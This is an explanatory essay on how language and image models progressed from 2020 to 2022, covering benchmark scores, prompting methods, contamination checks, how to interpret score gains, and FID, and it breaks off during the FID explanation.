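# How fast language and image models improved between 2020 and 2022, and how to judge whether the pace was staggering

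## The models, their dates and the claim to be judged

Large language models are computer programs that write text, and text-to-image models make pictures from written descriptions. Both improved a great deal between May 2020, when the San Francisco company OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-3, and November 2022, when it opened the chatbot ChatGPT to the public. Many people who followed the field called the pace staggering. Others saw the same systems as smoother versions of programs that still made elementary mistakes. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because "staggering" has several meanings, and the record can support one of them while contradicting another.

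### Language models

A language model takes in a passage split into tokens (short words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To write, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. In training, an algorithm runs the model on existing text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion.

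GPT-3's training data was about 300 billion tokens of text from a filtered crawl of the web, a smaller set of web pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. OpenAI drew more heavily on the sources it thought were better, so training went over Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the crawl. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) cites an estimate that a young American child hears around six million words a year. At that rate, hearing all of GPT-3's training text would take tens of thousands of years.

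Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, that comes to 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

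Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a model to each new task by fine-tuning it, which means changing its parameters by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead left the parameters alone and put a few examples into the model's input, a method called few-shot prompting. To get the capital of Brazil, for example, someone can write "France: Paris, Spain: Madrid, Lithuania: Vilnius, Brazil:" and let the model continue the pattern. The team typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. With one example the method is called one-shot prompting, and with only an instruction it is called zero-shot. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from the examples or just recognises one from its training, and much of the later argument depends on that question.

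The wording of a prompt also affects how well a model does, so a poor result may reflect a poor prompt. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook that its writers have kept updating, describes how placing the phrase "Let's think step by step" before the answer gets decent reasoning out of models even when the prompt contains no examples.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced one called HumanEval to test Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public computer code. The team wrote its 164 programming problems by hand because the training data already held solutions to many existing problems. Each problem describes a small function in English, and the model's program counts as correct only if it passes every automatic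 test. The score depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had a hundred attempts at each and only one had to succeed.

### Text-to-image models

OpenAI's DALL-E treated pictures like text, as a sequence of tokens to predict. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, first trained a network to compress a small picture into a grid of 32 by 32 image tokens, each with one of 8,192 possible values. They then trained a second network, with 12 billion parameters, to predict the tokens of a caption and then those of its picture, one at a time. The training data were 250 million pairs of pictures and text from the internet. To produce a new picture, a decoder turned the predicted grid back into pixels.

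Most of the later systems use diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture in many small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise it predicts until an image is left. The caption steers the process. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) preferred a method in which the network predicts the noise at each step both with and without the caption, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. This makes the pictures match their captions more closely but vary less.

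Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures to work out which caption belongs to which picture. It can therefore be used to judge how well an image fits a caption, but it doesn't generate images, though it often appears in lists of models that do. For most of the results in their paper, Ramesh and colleagues had DALL-E make 512 candidates per caption and used a model of this kind to pick the best, so those samples don't show DALL-E's typical output.

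### The systems in order

Dates are those of the first paper or public announcement.

| Date | System | Developer | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Language model that takes on new tasks through few-shot prompting |
| January 2021 | DALL-E | OpenAI | Text-to-image model that predicts a picture token by token |
| January 2021 | CLIP | OpenAI | Model that matches pictures with captions |
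| July 2021 | Codex | OpenAI | GPT model for writing computer code |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | Language model larger than GPT-3, with 280 billion parameters |
| December 2021 | GLIDE | OpenAI | Diffusion model that makes and edits pictures from text |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT | OpenAI | Version of GPT-3 that follows instructions |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | Language model a quarter of Gopher's size, with far more training text |
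| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | Language model with 540 billion parameters |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | Successor to DALL-E that uses diffusion |
| May 2022 | Imagen | Google | Diffusion model that relies on a large language model to read the caption |
| June 2022 | Parti | Google | Text-to-image model that predicts tokens, as DALL-E did |
| June 2022 | Minerva | Google | Version of PaLM for mathematics and science |
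| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Stability AI and academic partners | Diffusion model that anyone could download and run |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Chatbot built on a GPT-3.5 model |

A release date is only a rough guide to when an ability first existed. OpenAI built ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022, using the same methods as for InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022). Human trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked alternative answers, a second model learned to predict those rankings, and the chatbot was then trained to give answers that the second model rated highly. OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT's release (AIwire, 2022), so people who had last tried GPT-3 in 2020 saw two years of changes at once. Their surprise is therefore a poor measure of how much happened in November 2022.

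### How people received them

The GPT-3 paper appeared on 28 May 2020. The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls "no fanfare and much scoffing" about the cost of training a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains, and says that "disappointing" was the consensus. The word comes from a blog post, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, by another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist (2020), who had used GPT-2 enthusiastically. nostalgebraist complained that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2", when everyone already knew that bigger models did better. nostalgebraist also objected that extra examples in the prompt barely helped after the first on one suite of language tests, and that the arithmetic experiments gave the model fifty worked sums before each question, far more than anyone who can add would need. The result nostalgebraist found most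 remarkable was that GPT-3 could read the definition of a made-up word and use it sensibly in a sentence, but the paper covered this only briefly and the team had tried it only six times.

It is doubtful that this was the consensus. Gwern was a firm believer in larger models, was writing two years later, and gives that one post as the example. Readers commenting under the post disagreed with it from the start. One pointed out that the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that the same design would become more capable with size, and that OpenAI had now confirmed this. By February 2021, participants in a workshop reported in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) had found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more data. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey from Stanford University,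 also called GPT-3's behaviour surprising, but noted that on some tests it still lost to models trained specifically for them.

Using GPT-3 seems to have changed people's opinion of it in 2020, since the model was much the same in December as in May. Gwern says that within half a year samples of its writing had been "wowing people for months". In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), he had urged readers to look at samples because benchmark graphs give little feel for the model. By 2022, by his account, critics were making the opposite complaint, that larger models obviously did better and so the results were uninteresting.

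By that summer, outsiders could see the progress as well as specialists could, and the general press caught up. In a New York Times column of 24 August 2022, *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*, Roose (2022) described several days of playing with DALL-E 2 and argued that the public should pay closer attention. He quoted Jack Clark, a co-chair of the AI Index, as saying, "It feels like we're going from spring to summer." Clark meant that vague suggestions of progress and a few green shoots had given way to everything being in bloom. Roose also reported that Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had sharply raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036.

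Clark knew the field well but was not a detached observer, since he co-wrote both the GPT-3 paper and the CLIP paper. Roose does not name the sceptics in his column. He summarises their view as being that models like GPT-3 were "glorified parrots" repeating their training data, that AI was nowhere near replacing people in a wide variety of jobs, and that artificial general intelligence, a machine able to think for itself, was still decades off. Most of this is compatible with Clark's claim about how much the output had improved in a few years, because the sceptics were mostly describing how far it still had to go.

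### What "staggering" could mean

GPT-3 shows how one improvement can be staggering in one sense and ordinary in another. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues report a large gain of 18 percentage points over the previous best result. They also plotted the model's prediction error against training compute. The error follows a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by about the same fraction. GPT-3 continued the curve from smaller models for another two orders of magnitude with only a slight departure, so anyone who trusted that curve would have expected an error close to the one reported.

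They might still have been astonished by the test. A curve for average error does not show which skills will appear as the error falls, and Brown and colleagues had called it only "plausible" that few-shot prompting would improve as strongly. Shortly before, other researchers had concluded from results on the same last-word test that making models larger was not the way forward. So even a claim that a result beat expectations has to specify what was measured and whose expectations it beat.

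The word covers at least five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The gains were large in units that mean something | Big rises on tasks people care about, set against a human score or the choices of human raters, that hold up on fresh questions | Rises that come from test questions in the training data, or that disappear when someone rewords the task |
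| The gains were large for the resources spent | Better results from the same compute and data | Results no better than the extra compute would buy on the existing trend |
| The gains were faster than in other years | A steeper rise on the same measure in 2020–2022 than both before and after | A steady slope throughout, or a steeper one since |
| The gains beat informed expectations | Forecasts from knowledgeable people, on record beforehand, that mostly fell short of the outcome | Forecasts that were about right or too high |
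| The gains point to machines that surpass humans at intellectual tasks | Old weaknesses that shrink across many kinds of work, and a reason to expect the trend to carry on past human level | The same faults in every larger model, or progress confined to a few kinds of task |

An exchange under the 2020 post shows why forecasts need to be on record. One commenter suspected hindsight bias and asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model of 175 billion parameters before seeing the results. nostalgebraist replied that existing trends already implied better performance, and that fine-tuned models would stay ahead on most tasks. That may well be what nostalgebraist would have said in April 2020, but nobody can check it, just as nobody can check the memories of people who recall being amazed.

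Evidence about resources is easier to find because developers sometimes run nearly controlled comparisons. Nichol and colleagues trained GLIDE on the same dataset as DALL-E with roughly the same compute, and human raters still preferred GLIDE's pictures. That gain came from a better method, whereas GPT-3 kept almost the same design as GPT-2 and got its gains from size and data. Both could count as large improvements, but they support different guesses about what happens when the money for bigger computers runs short.

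The claim about surpassing humans is somewhat independent of the others. A person could grant that progress from 2020 to 2022 was large, cheap, unusually fast and unforeseen, and still think it was progress only towards a very good imitator of text and pictures. Conversely, slow and fully expected gains would eventually reach human level if nothing stopped them.

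## Measuring the gains of language models on benchmarks

Claims that language models made large gains rest mostly on a few benchmarks, most often MMLU, MATH, GSM8K, HumanEval and BIG-Bench Hard. Scores on all five were far higher at the end of 2022 than those of the first large models. But the early and late scores that people compare often came from tests run in different ways. A fairer comparison usually shows a smaller gain, though sometimes a larger one.

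### What the tests contain

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students gathered the questions from free sources such as practice exams. In one law question, a salesman ignores a warning sign and is hurt by an explosive buried in a driveway, and the model has to choose the correct explanation of whether he can recover damages. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%.

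The MMLU paper reports that unspecialised workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%, and estimates that experts would score 89.8%. The expert estimate is based on the 95th-percentile scores of real exam candidates where these were available, and on educated guesses elsewhere. It therefore describes a panel of strong candidates, each sitting their own subject, and probably no single person could match it.

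MATH consists of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model must work out how many different pairs he can choose (seven). The model writes out its answer and a program checks it against the correct one, so guessing scores close to zero. For a human comparison, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and got the other two wrong through arithmetic errors. These scores are useful but rough reference points, because each problem is worth five percentage points and each type of person is represented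 by only one or two people.

GSM8K, from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), is much easier. Its 8,500 school word problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. For example, if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, how many does each person get? Only the final number is graded, and guessing again scores near zero. The team did not measure how well people do, but thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

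HumanEval's 164 programming problems vary widely in difficulty. Chen and colleagues found that Codex had a 90% chance of writing a working function to add one to every number in a list, a 17% chance for adding up the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.5% chance for undoing a simple code that shuffles letters in groups of three. They compared some of the problems to easy software interview questions, but gave no score for human programmers.

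BIG-Bench Hard, the last of these benchmarks, was released in October 2022. Suzgun and colleagues took 23 tasks from a large shared collection, choosing those on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater (*Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, 2022). One task describes people swapping balls and asks who ends up with which. Across all the tasks, guessing scores about 26%, the average rater scored 67.7%, and the best rater on each task averaged 94.4%.

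### Chain of thought and majority votes

Two techniques from early 2022 account for much of the rise in the mathematics scores, and neither changes the model's parameters.

In ordinary few-shot prompting, each example consists of a question and its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working to each example so that the model would write out its own working before answering, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. One test question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. After ordinary examples, the model answered 27. After examples with working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. With eight such examples, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 56.9%.

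A longer answer also lets the model do more computation, which might have explained the gain. To check, the team had LaMDA, another Google model, write a row of dots in place of the working. It scored 6.4%, against 6.5% with ordinary prompting and 14.3% with a chain of thought. Putting the working after the answer didn't help either, nor did writing only an equation. So the benefit seems to come from writing out the intermediate steps in words before answering.

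The gain from chain of thought also depends on the size of the model. With it, the smallest PaLM, which has 8 billion parameters, fell from 4.9% to 4.1% on GSM8K, while the 62-billion-parameter version rose from 9.6% to 29.9%. When Hendrycks and colleagues had models write out solutions before answering MATH problems in 2021, accuracy fell. Chain of thought mostly helped only the larger models, so it was not simply an overlooked trick that would have worked on any model.

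Writing the prompt still took some skill. Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them failed to write a chain-of-thought prompt that made this work, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. If only the first two had tried, the result would have looked like a limit of the model. This is the usual problem with elicitation, the prompting and sampling used to draw out what a trained model can do, because a low score can always mean that nobody has yet found the right prompt or sampling method.

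The other technique is a majority vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model write 40 solutions to the same problem, with some randomness so they differed, and then took the most common final answer. This helps because wrong solutions tend to give many different answers, while correct ones must all give the same one. On GSM8K, it raised PaLM's score from 56.5% to 74.4%.

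Voting, which takes a model's most common answer, is fairer than counting a problem as solved if any of a hundred attempts is right, because it produces a single answer without anyone needing to know the solution. On MATH, the 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva scored 43.4% by vote, but 84.5% when one correct answer among 256 was enough. The higher score includes some correct answers reached by luck through faulty reasoning. Voting only works for questions with a fixed answer, and generating 40 solutions takes about 40 times the computation of generating one.

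Cobbe and colleagues estimated that ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems. Less than a year later, Minerva combined chains of thought with a vote and solved 78.5% with nearly twenty thousand times fewer parameters.

### The best scores from 2020 to 2022

The record score on MMLU rose in several steps. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports 67.6% for Chinchilla, 7.6 points more than Gopher. *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung et al., 2024; first released in October 2022) reports 75.2% for Flan-PaLM, which Google made by training PaLM further on about 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions.

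The big jump on MATH came from Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They trained PaLM further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. This training text kept its formulas intact, unlike most earlier collections of web text.

| Benchmark | Reported | Model | Score | How it got the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
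| MMLU | September 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% | Few-shot |
| MMLU | September 2020 | UnifiedQA | 48.9% | Fine-tuned on other question-answering tests |
| MMLU | December 2021 | Gopher | 60.0% | Few-shot |
| MMLU | March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.6% | Few-shot |
| MMLU | October 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 75.2% | Fine-tuned on instructions, chain of thought, vote |
| MATH | March 2021 | GPT-3 | 5.2% | Few-shot |
| MATH | March 2021 | GPT-2 | 6.9% | Extra training on mathematics exercises |
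| MATH | June 2022 | Minerva | 33.6% | Chain of thought, one answer |
| MATH | June 2022 | Minerva | 50.3% | Chain of thought, vote over 64 answers |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | GPT-3 | 55% | Fine-tuned, calculator, second model picks from 100 answers |
| GSM8K | 2022 | PaLM | 56.9% | Chain of thought, one answer |
| GSM8K | June 2022 | Minerva | 78.5% | Chain of thought, vote over 40 answers |
| HumanEval | July 2021 | GPT-3 family, 12 billion parameters | 0% | One attempt |
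| HumanEval | July 2021 | Codex | 28.8% | One attempt |
| HumanEval | July 2021 | Codex-S | 37.7% | One attempt, extra training on short functions |
| HumanEval | July 2022 | code-davinci-002 (later Codex) | 47.0% | One attempt |
| BIG-Bench Hard | October 2022 | code-davinci-002 | 56.6% | Few-shot, direct answers |
| BIG-Bench Hard | October 2022 | code-davinci-002 | 73.9% | Few-shot, chain of thought |

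*CodeT* (2022), a paper from Microsoft, raised the HumanEval score from 47.0% to 65.8% by having the same model write many candidate programs and tests for them, then choosing programs that passed. Like a vote, this method uses no outside knowledge of the right answer.

Without Minerva's extra mathematical training, PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH. That training added about 25 points, and voting among Minerva's answers added another 17. OpenAI's newest public model at the time scored 19.1% with the same prompts, so not all progress on MATH depended on such specialised training.

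A score of 50% on MATH is higher than that of the student who disliked mathematics but lower than those of the other five. Poland's national school-leaving exam in mathematics allows a comparison with far more people. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 57% on it, equal to the national average in 2021, and the largest Minerva scored 65%.

### How large is a rise of 31 points?

MMLU accuracy rose by 31.3 percentage points from GPT-3 to Flan-PaLM. But what a gain of one point means depends on the starting score. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half. The logit scale is meant to account for this by stretching differences near 0% and 100%. It replaces an accuracy p with ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

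The MMLU score rose from 43.9%, or ln(0.439/0.561) = −0.25 in logits, to 75.2%, or ln(0.752/0.248) = 1.11, a gain of about 1.35 logits. The MATH score rose from 6.9% (−2.60 logits) to 50.3% (0.01), a gain of about 2.61. MATH gained about 1.4 times as much as MMLU in percentage points and nearly twice as much in logits. The odds of a right answer rose roughly fourfold on MMLU and nearly fourteenfold on MATH.

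This comparison understates the gain on MMLU, because blind guessing alone scores 25%. Suppose a model can answer some share of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Its score is then that share plus a quarter of the remainder, so the share it can answer is (score − 25%) / 75%. By this formula, GPT-3 could answer 25.2% of the questions and guessed another 18.7% correctly, while Flan-PaLM could answer 66.9%. The gain becomes 41.7 points, close to the gain on MATH, and 1.79 in logits. The same formula gives 12.7% for the Mechanical Turk workers and 86.4% for the estimated experts. The correction is rough, since a model that can rule out two options guesses better than blindly.

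Flan-PaLM's 75.2%, like Minerva's 50.3%, relies on a vote. Flan-PaLM scored 72.2% with direct answers. The table shows how much these choices affect scores.

| Comparison | From | To | Rise in points | Rise in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, as reported | 43.9% | 75.2% | 31.3 | 1.35 |
| MMLU, corrected for guessing | 25.2% | 66.9% | 41.7 | 1.79 |
| MMLU, corrected, without a vote | 25.2% | 62.9% | 37.7 | 1.62 |
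| MATH, with a vote | 6.9% | 50.3% | 43.4 | 2.61 |
| MATH, one answer | 6.9% | 33.6% | 26.7 | 1.92 |

Without majority voting, MMLU improved more in points and MATH improved more in logits, and there is no neutral way to decide which gain was larger. Logits are better for comparing changes near the top of a test with changes in the middle, but near the bottom they turn small differences in score into large ones. If the MATH comparison starts from GPT-3's 5.2% instead of 6.9%, those 1.7 points add 0.30 logits, as much as a rise from 50% to over 57%. HumanEval's rise from 0% has no value in logits because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Still, both mathematics and general knowledge improved a great deal on every version of the calculation.

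### Why two scores may not be comparable

The standard comparisons use odd starting scores. On MMLU they start from GPT-3, but UnifiedQA held the record in 2020, with 48.9% and about a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters, because its developers had fine-tuned it on other sets of questions. Flan-PaLM also had extra training on other tasks, so UnifiedQA is arguably the better starting point, which makes the gain 26 points. The 6.9% starting score on MATH comes from GPT-2, a 2019 model, after extra training on school exercises. It is the best score in the original paper but weak evidence of GPT-3's ability.

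Training aimed at a particular test can raise a score a long way without much general improvement. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes using a larger model, GPT-3.5, to generate many problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions. Training on these raised the GSM8K score of a model with only 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2%. When a second small model picked the best of its answers, the score reached 81.5%, which was higher than Minerva's with 540 billion parameters but doesn't show that the small model was better at mathematics in general.

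Wang and colleagues tested two successive versions of OpenAI's Codex on GSM8K with the same eight worked examples. The older version, code-davinci-001, scored 14.6% with a single answer and 23.4% with a majority vote over many answers. The newer one scored 60.1% and 78.0%. Using the same method for both versions still leaves a gain of 45.5 points with single answers and 54.6 with votes. This is among the best evidence that the models themselves improved quickly, and not just the methods for questioning them. However, OpenAI hadn't disclosed what the models were trained on, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from more training on similar problems.

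Even identical setups can give different scores. Wei and colleagues tested the same code-davinci-002 with the same examples and got 63.1%, three points more. Small tests also add noise. HumanEval has so few problems that choosing different ones of the same kind could move a score of 29% by up to about seven points either way. Gaps of a few points between models, which often decide who holds a record, may therefore not reflect a real difference in ability. Most of the gains from 2020 to 2022 were too large for this noise to matter.

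#### Contamination

If test questions or their answers are in a model's training data, a high score may only reflect memory. This contamination is a risk for MMLU and MATH, since many of their questions came from public websites. HumanEval's problems were new in July 2021, but OpenAI then published them on GitHub, the source of Codex's training data, so later models could have trained on them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022), which compared Codex with rival models, could not rule this out for the public version of Codex because its training data was unknown.

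Lewkowycz and colleagues checked Minerva for contamination more carefully than most. They took the 100 MATH problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved most confidently, searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for similar text, and read the 250 closest matches. None contained the problems. They also reworded 20 solved problems or changed the numbers, and found no clear drop in accuracy. Excluding answers that closely resembled the official solutions made little difference to the score.

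Contamination probably explains little of Minerva's gain, because a model that had mainly memorised the answers should have done worse when the numbers in the problems changed. The evidence is limited, since the search left out the 780 billion tokens on which PaLM had originally trained, and 20 altered problems is a small sample. For models whose developers published no such checks, it remains unclear how much contamination contributed.

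#### Faulty questions and lucky answers

Some test questions make no sense or are marked with the wrong answer. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the questions in GSM8K have such flaws. A few flawed questions matter little when models score 50%, but at 95% they can account for most of the remaining errors.

Automatic marking that checks only the final answer can also give credit for faulty reasoning. In a sample of 100 MATH problems, Lewkowycz and colleagues found faulty reasoning behind about 8% of Minerva's correct answers, and behind 30% on the hardest level. The score therefore somewhat overstates how often the model could solve a problem, mostly on difficult problems.

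#### Which tests get attention

People who write benchmarks choose how difficult they are. Cobbe and colleagues wanted GSM8K to be hard for the best models without being intractable. That is sensible for comparing methods, but it also meant that scores were likely to rise soon. BIG-Bench Hard includes only tasks that models had so far failed, so its scores started low by design. Rapid gains on these tests are real, but the tests are a poor sample of everything a language model might be asked to do. Tests on which scores hardly change, or fall as models grow, get less attention.

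### Tests on which larger models gained little or got worse

An average can hide such cases. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most MMLU subjects and passed 90% in four of them, but it did worse than Gopher in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and questions about moral scenarios. In MMLU's first results, three versions of GPT-3 with between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters all scored about 25%, no better than guessing, and only the largest version did better. From the three smaller versions alone, a reader would have concluded that size made no difference.

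*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test from the period on which larger models seemed to do worse. Its 817 questions, such as what happens to someone who cracks their knuckles a lot, tempt people into common misconceptions. The best model tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. This makes sense for programs trained to continue text, because the internet is full of confident claims that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and a better predictor reproduces such claims more faithfully.

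Later progress on TruthfulQA came more from training on human preferences than from model size. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but improved a lot after training with human feedback.

In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse, and the organisers picked 11 winners. In one winning task, the model must end a well-known saying with a specified wrong word, but larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2023) tested the largest PaLM, which was trained with more compute than any model in the contest, on the 11 tasks. Performance still got worse with size on four tasks, but on six it fell at first and then recovered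 in the largest model.

We can't tell from these tasks how common the problem is, because the contestants went looking for failures. But the tasks are evidence that increasing a model's size doesn't improve everything, and that a decline from small to medium models isn't necessarily permanent.

### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

Models have since reached the top of all five tests, so the scores from 2022 are now of historical interest only.

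- MMLU is saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the ceiling to separate the best models, and Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors and corrected a portion of them.
- MATH is saturated too, and researchers have turned to harder sets such as the Olympiad problems of *MathNet* (2026), on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% and GPT-5 69.3%.
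- GSM8K has been close to its ceiling since GPT-4 scored 92% in 2023, and there is now a cleaned-up version called GSM8K-Platinum.
- HumanEval is saturated at above 90%, and an extended version, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many automatic tests to catch programs that only look correct.
- BIG-Bench Hard is saturated as well, and in 2025 Google researchers replaced each of its 23 tasks with a harder one in BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

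### Comparing two models like for like

1. Decide which tests to run before seeing any results, and report all of them, including those on which nothing changed.
2. Use the same questions for both models, if possible questions written after both had finished training. Remove the ones with faulty answers.
3. Give both models the same tools and number of attempts, and the same rule for choosing a final answer. If that rule is a vote, give the single-answer score as well.
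4. Put equal effort into prompting each model. The same wording for both isn't enough, because a chain of thought can help a large model and harm a small one.
5. Compare fine-tuned models with fine-tuned models, and note any training aimed at the test.
6. Change the wording or the numbers in a sample of the questions and see whether either model's score drops.
7. Correct multiple-choice scores for guessing. Then give the difference in both points and logits, with a margin of error that reflects the number of questions.
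8. For a human comparison, say who the people were, how many took part and how long they had.

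## Measuring the gains of image models

Between January 2021 and June 2022, the usual error score for text-to-image models fell from about 28 to 7, and people comparing pictures side by side usually preferred the newer models. Most of this evidence concerns how good the pictures looked. The results were much weaker on whether the pictures showed what the user had asked for. In one 2022 experiment with simple requests, such as a box on a knife, people accepted only about one picture in five as matching the request.

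### From caption to picture

DALL-E splits a caption, such as "a red cube on top of a blue cube", into at most 256 tokens. It then predicts the picture's 1,024 image tokens one at a time, each based on the whole caption and the image tokens chosen so far. Ramesh and colleagues compressed pictures into tokens because predicting individual pixels would have needed far too much memory. The compression loses fine detail, such as the texture of fur or the writing on a shopfront, which makes DALL-E's pictures look blurry.

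The diffusion models have a separate text encoder, a network that turns the caption into lists of numbers. The image network uses these numbers each time it removes noise. GLIDE's text encoder has about 1.2 billion of the main model's 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on the same captioned pictures as the rest of the model. The main model makes a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, and a second diffusion model enlarges it to 256 by 256.

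The method GLIDE uses to exaggerate the effect of the caption is called guidance. If x is the noisy picture, c the caption and ε the network's prediction of the noise, then at each step the program removes

ε(x, no caption) + s × [ε(x, c) − ε(x, no caption)]

The number s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the program uses its ordinary prediction given the caption, and at s = 3 it triples the difference the caption makes. Very high values can give the pictures garish colours.

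For DALL-E 2, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, added a step between the caption and the picture. CLIP represents captions and pictures as lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a caption that belong together. A network called the prior reads the caption and predicts z, the list that CLIP would give to a suitable picture. A diffusion model then draws a picture from z, and two more enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. In symbols:

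P(picture | caption) = P(picture | z, caption) × P(z | caption)

This extra step probably explains why DALL-E 2 had more trouble than GLIDE with the two cubes. To match most pictures with their captions, CLIP only needs to detect which things are present. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that z does not clearly record which colour belongs to which object. If so, the network that draws the picture receives the objects and colours without a clear indication of which cube should be red and which blue.

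Imagen encodes captions with T5-XXL, an existing language model trained only on text. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, left T5-XXL's parameters unchanged and trained diffusion models to generate pictures from its output. They found that a larger text encoder improved the pictures more than a larger image network did. T5-XXL and CLIP's text encoder did about equally well on simple captions, but human raters preferred the pictures made with T5-XXL in all 11 categories of a harder test. Some of the progress in image models therefore came from progress in language models, which image researchers could reuse.

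Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels. This takes much less computation than working on the pixels directly. Parti predicts image tokens in sequence, like the earlier DALL-E, but adds a separate text encoder, according to *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023), a review of AI-generated art.

### What FID measures

The score that fell from 28 to 7, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a set of real ones, so lower is better. The calculation has three steps.

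1. Run every picture through Inception, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and record the 2,048 numbers with which it describes the picture.
2. For each set of pictures, work out the average of these numbers, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which shows how much each number varies and which ones vary together.
3. Combine the results for the real pictures (r) and the generated ones (g):

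FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½), where the subscript 9 stands for the generated set

, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

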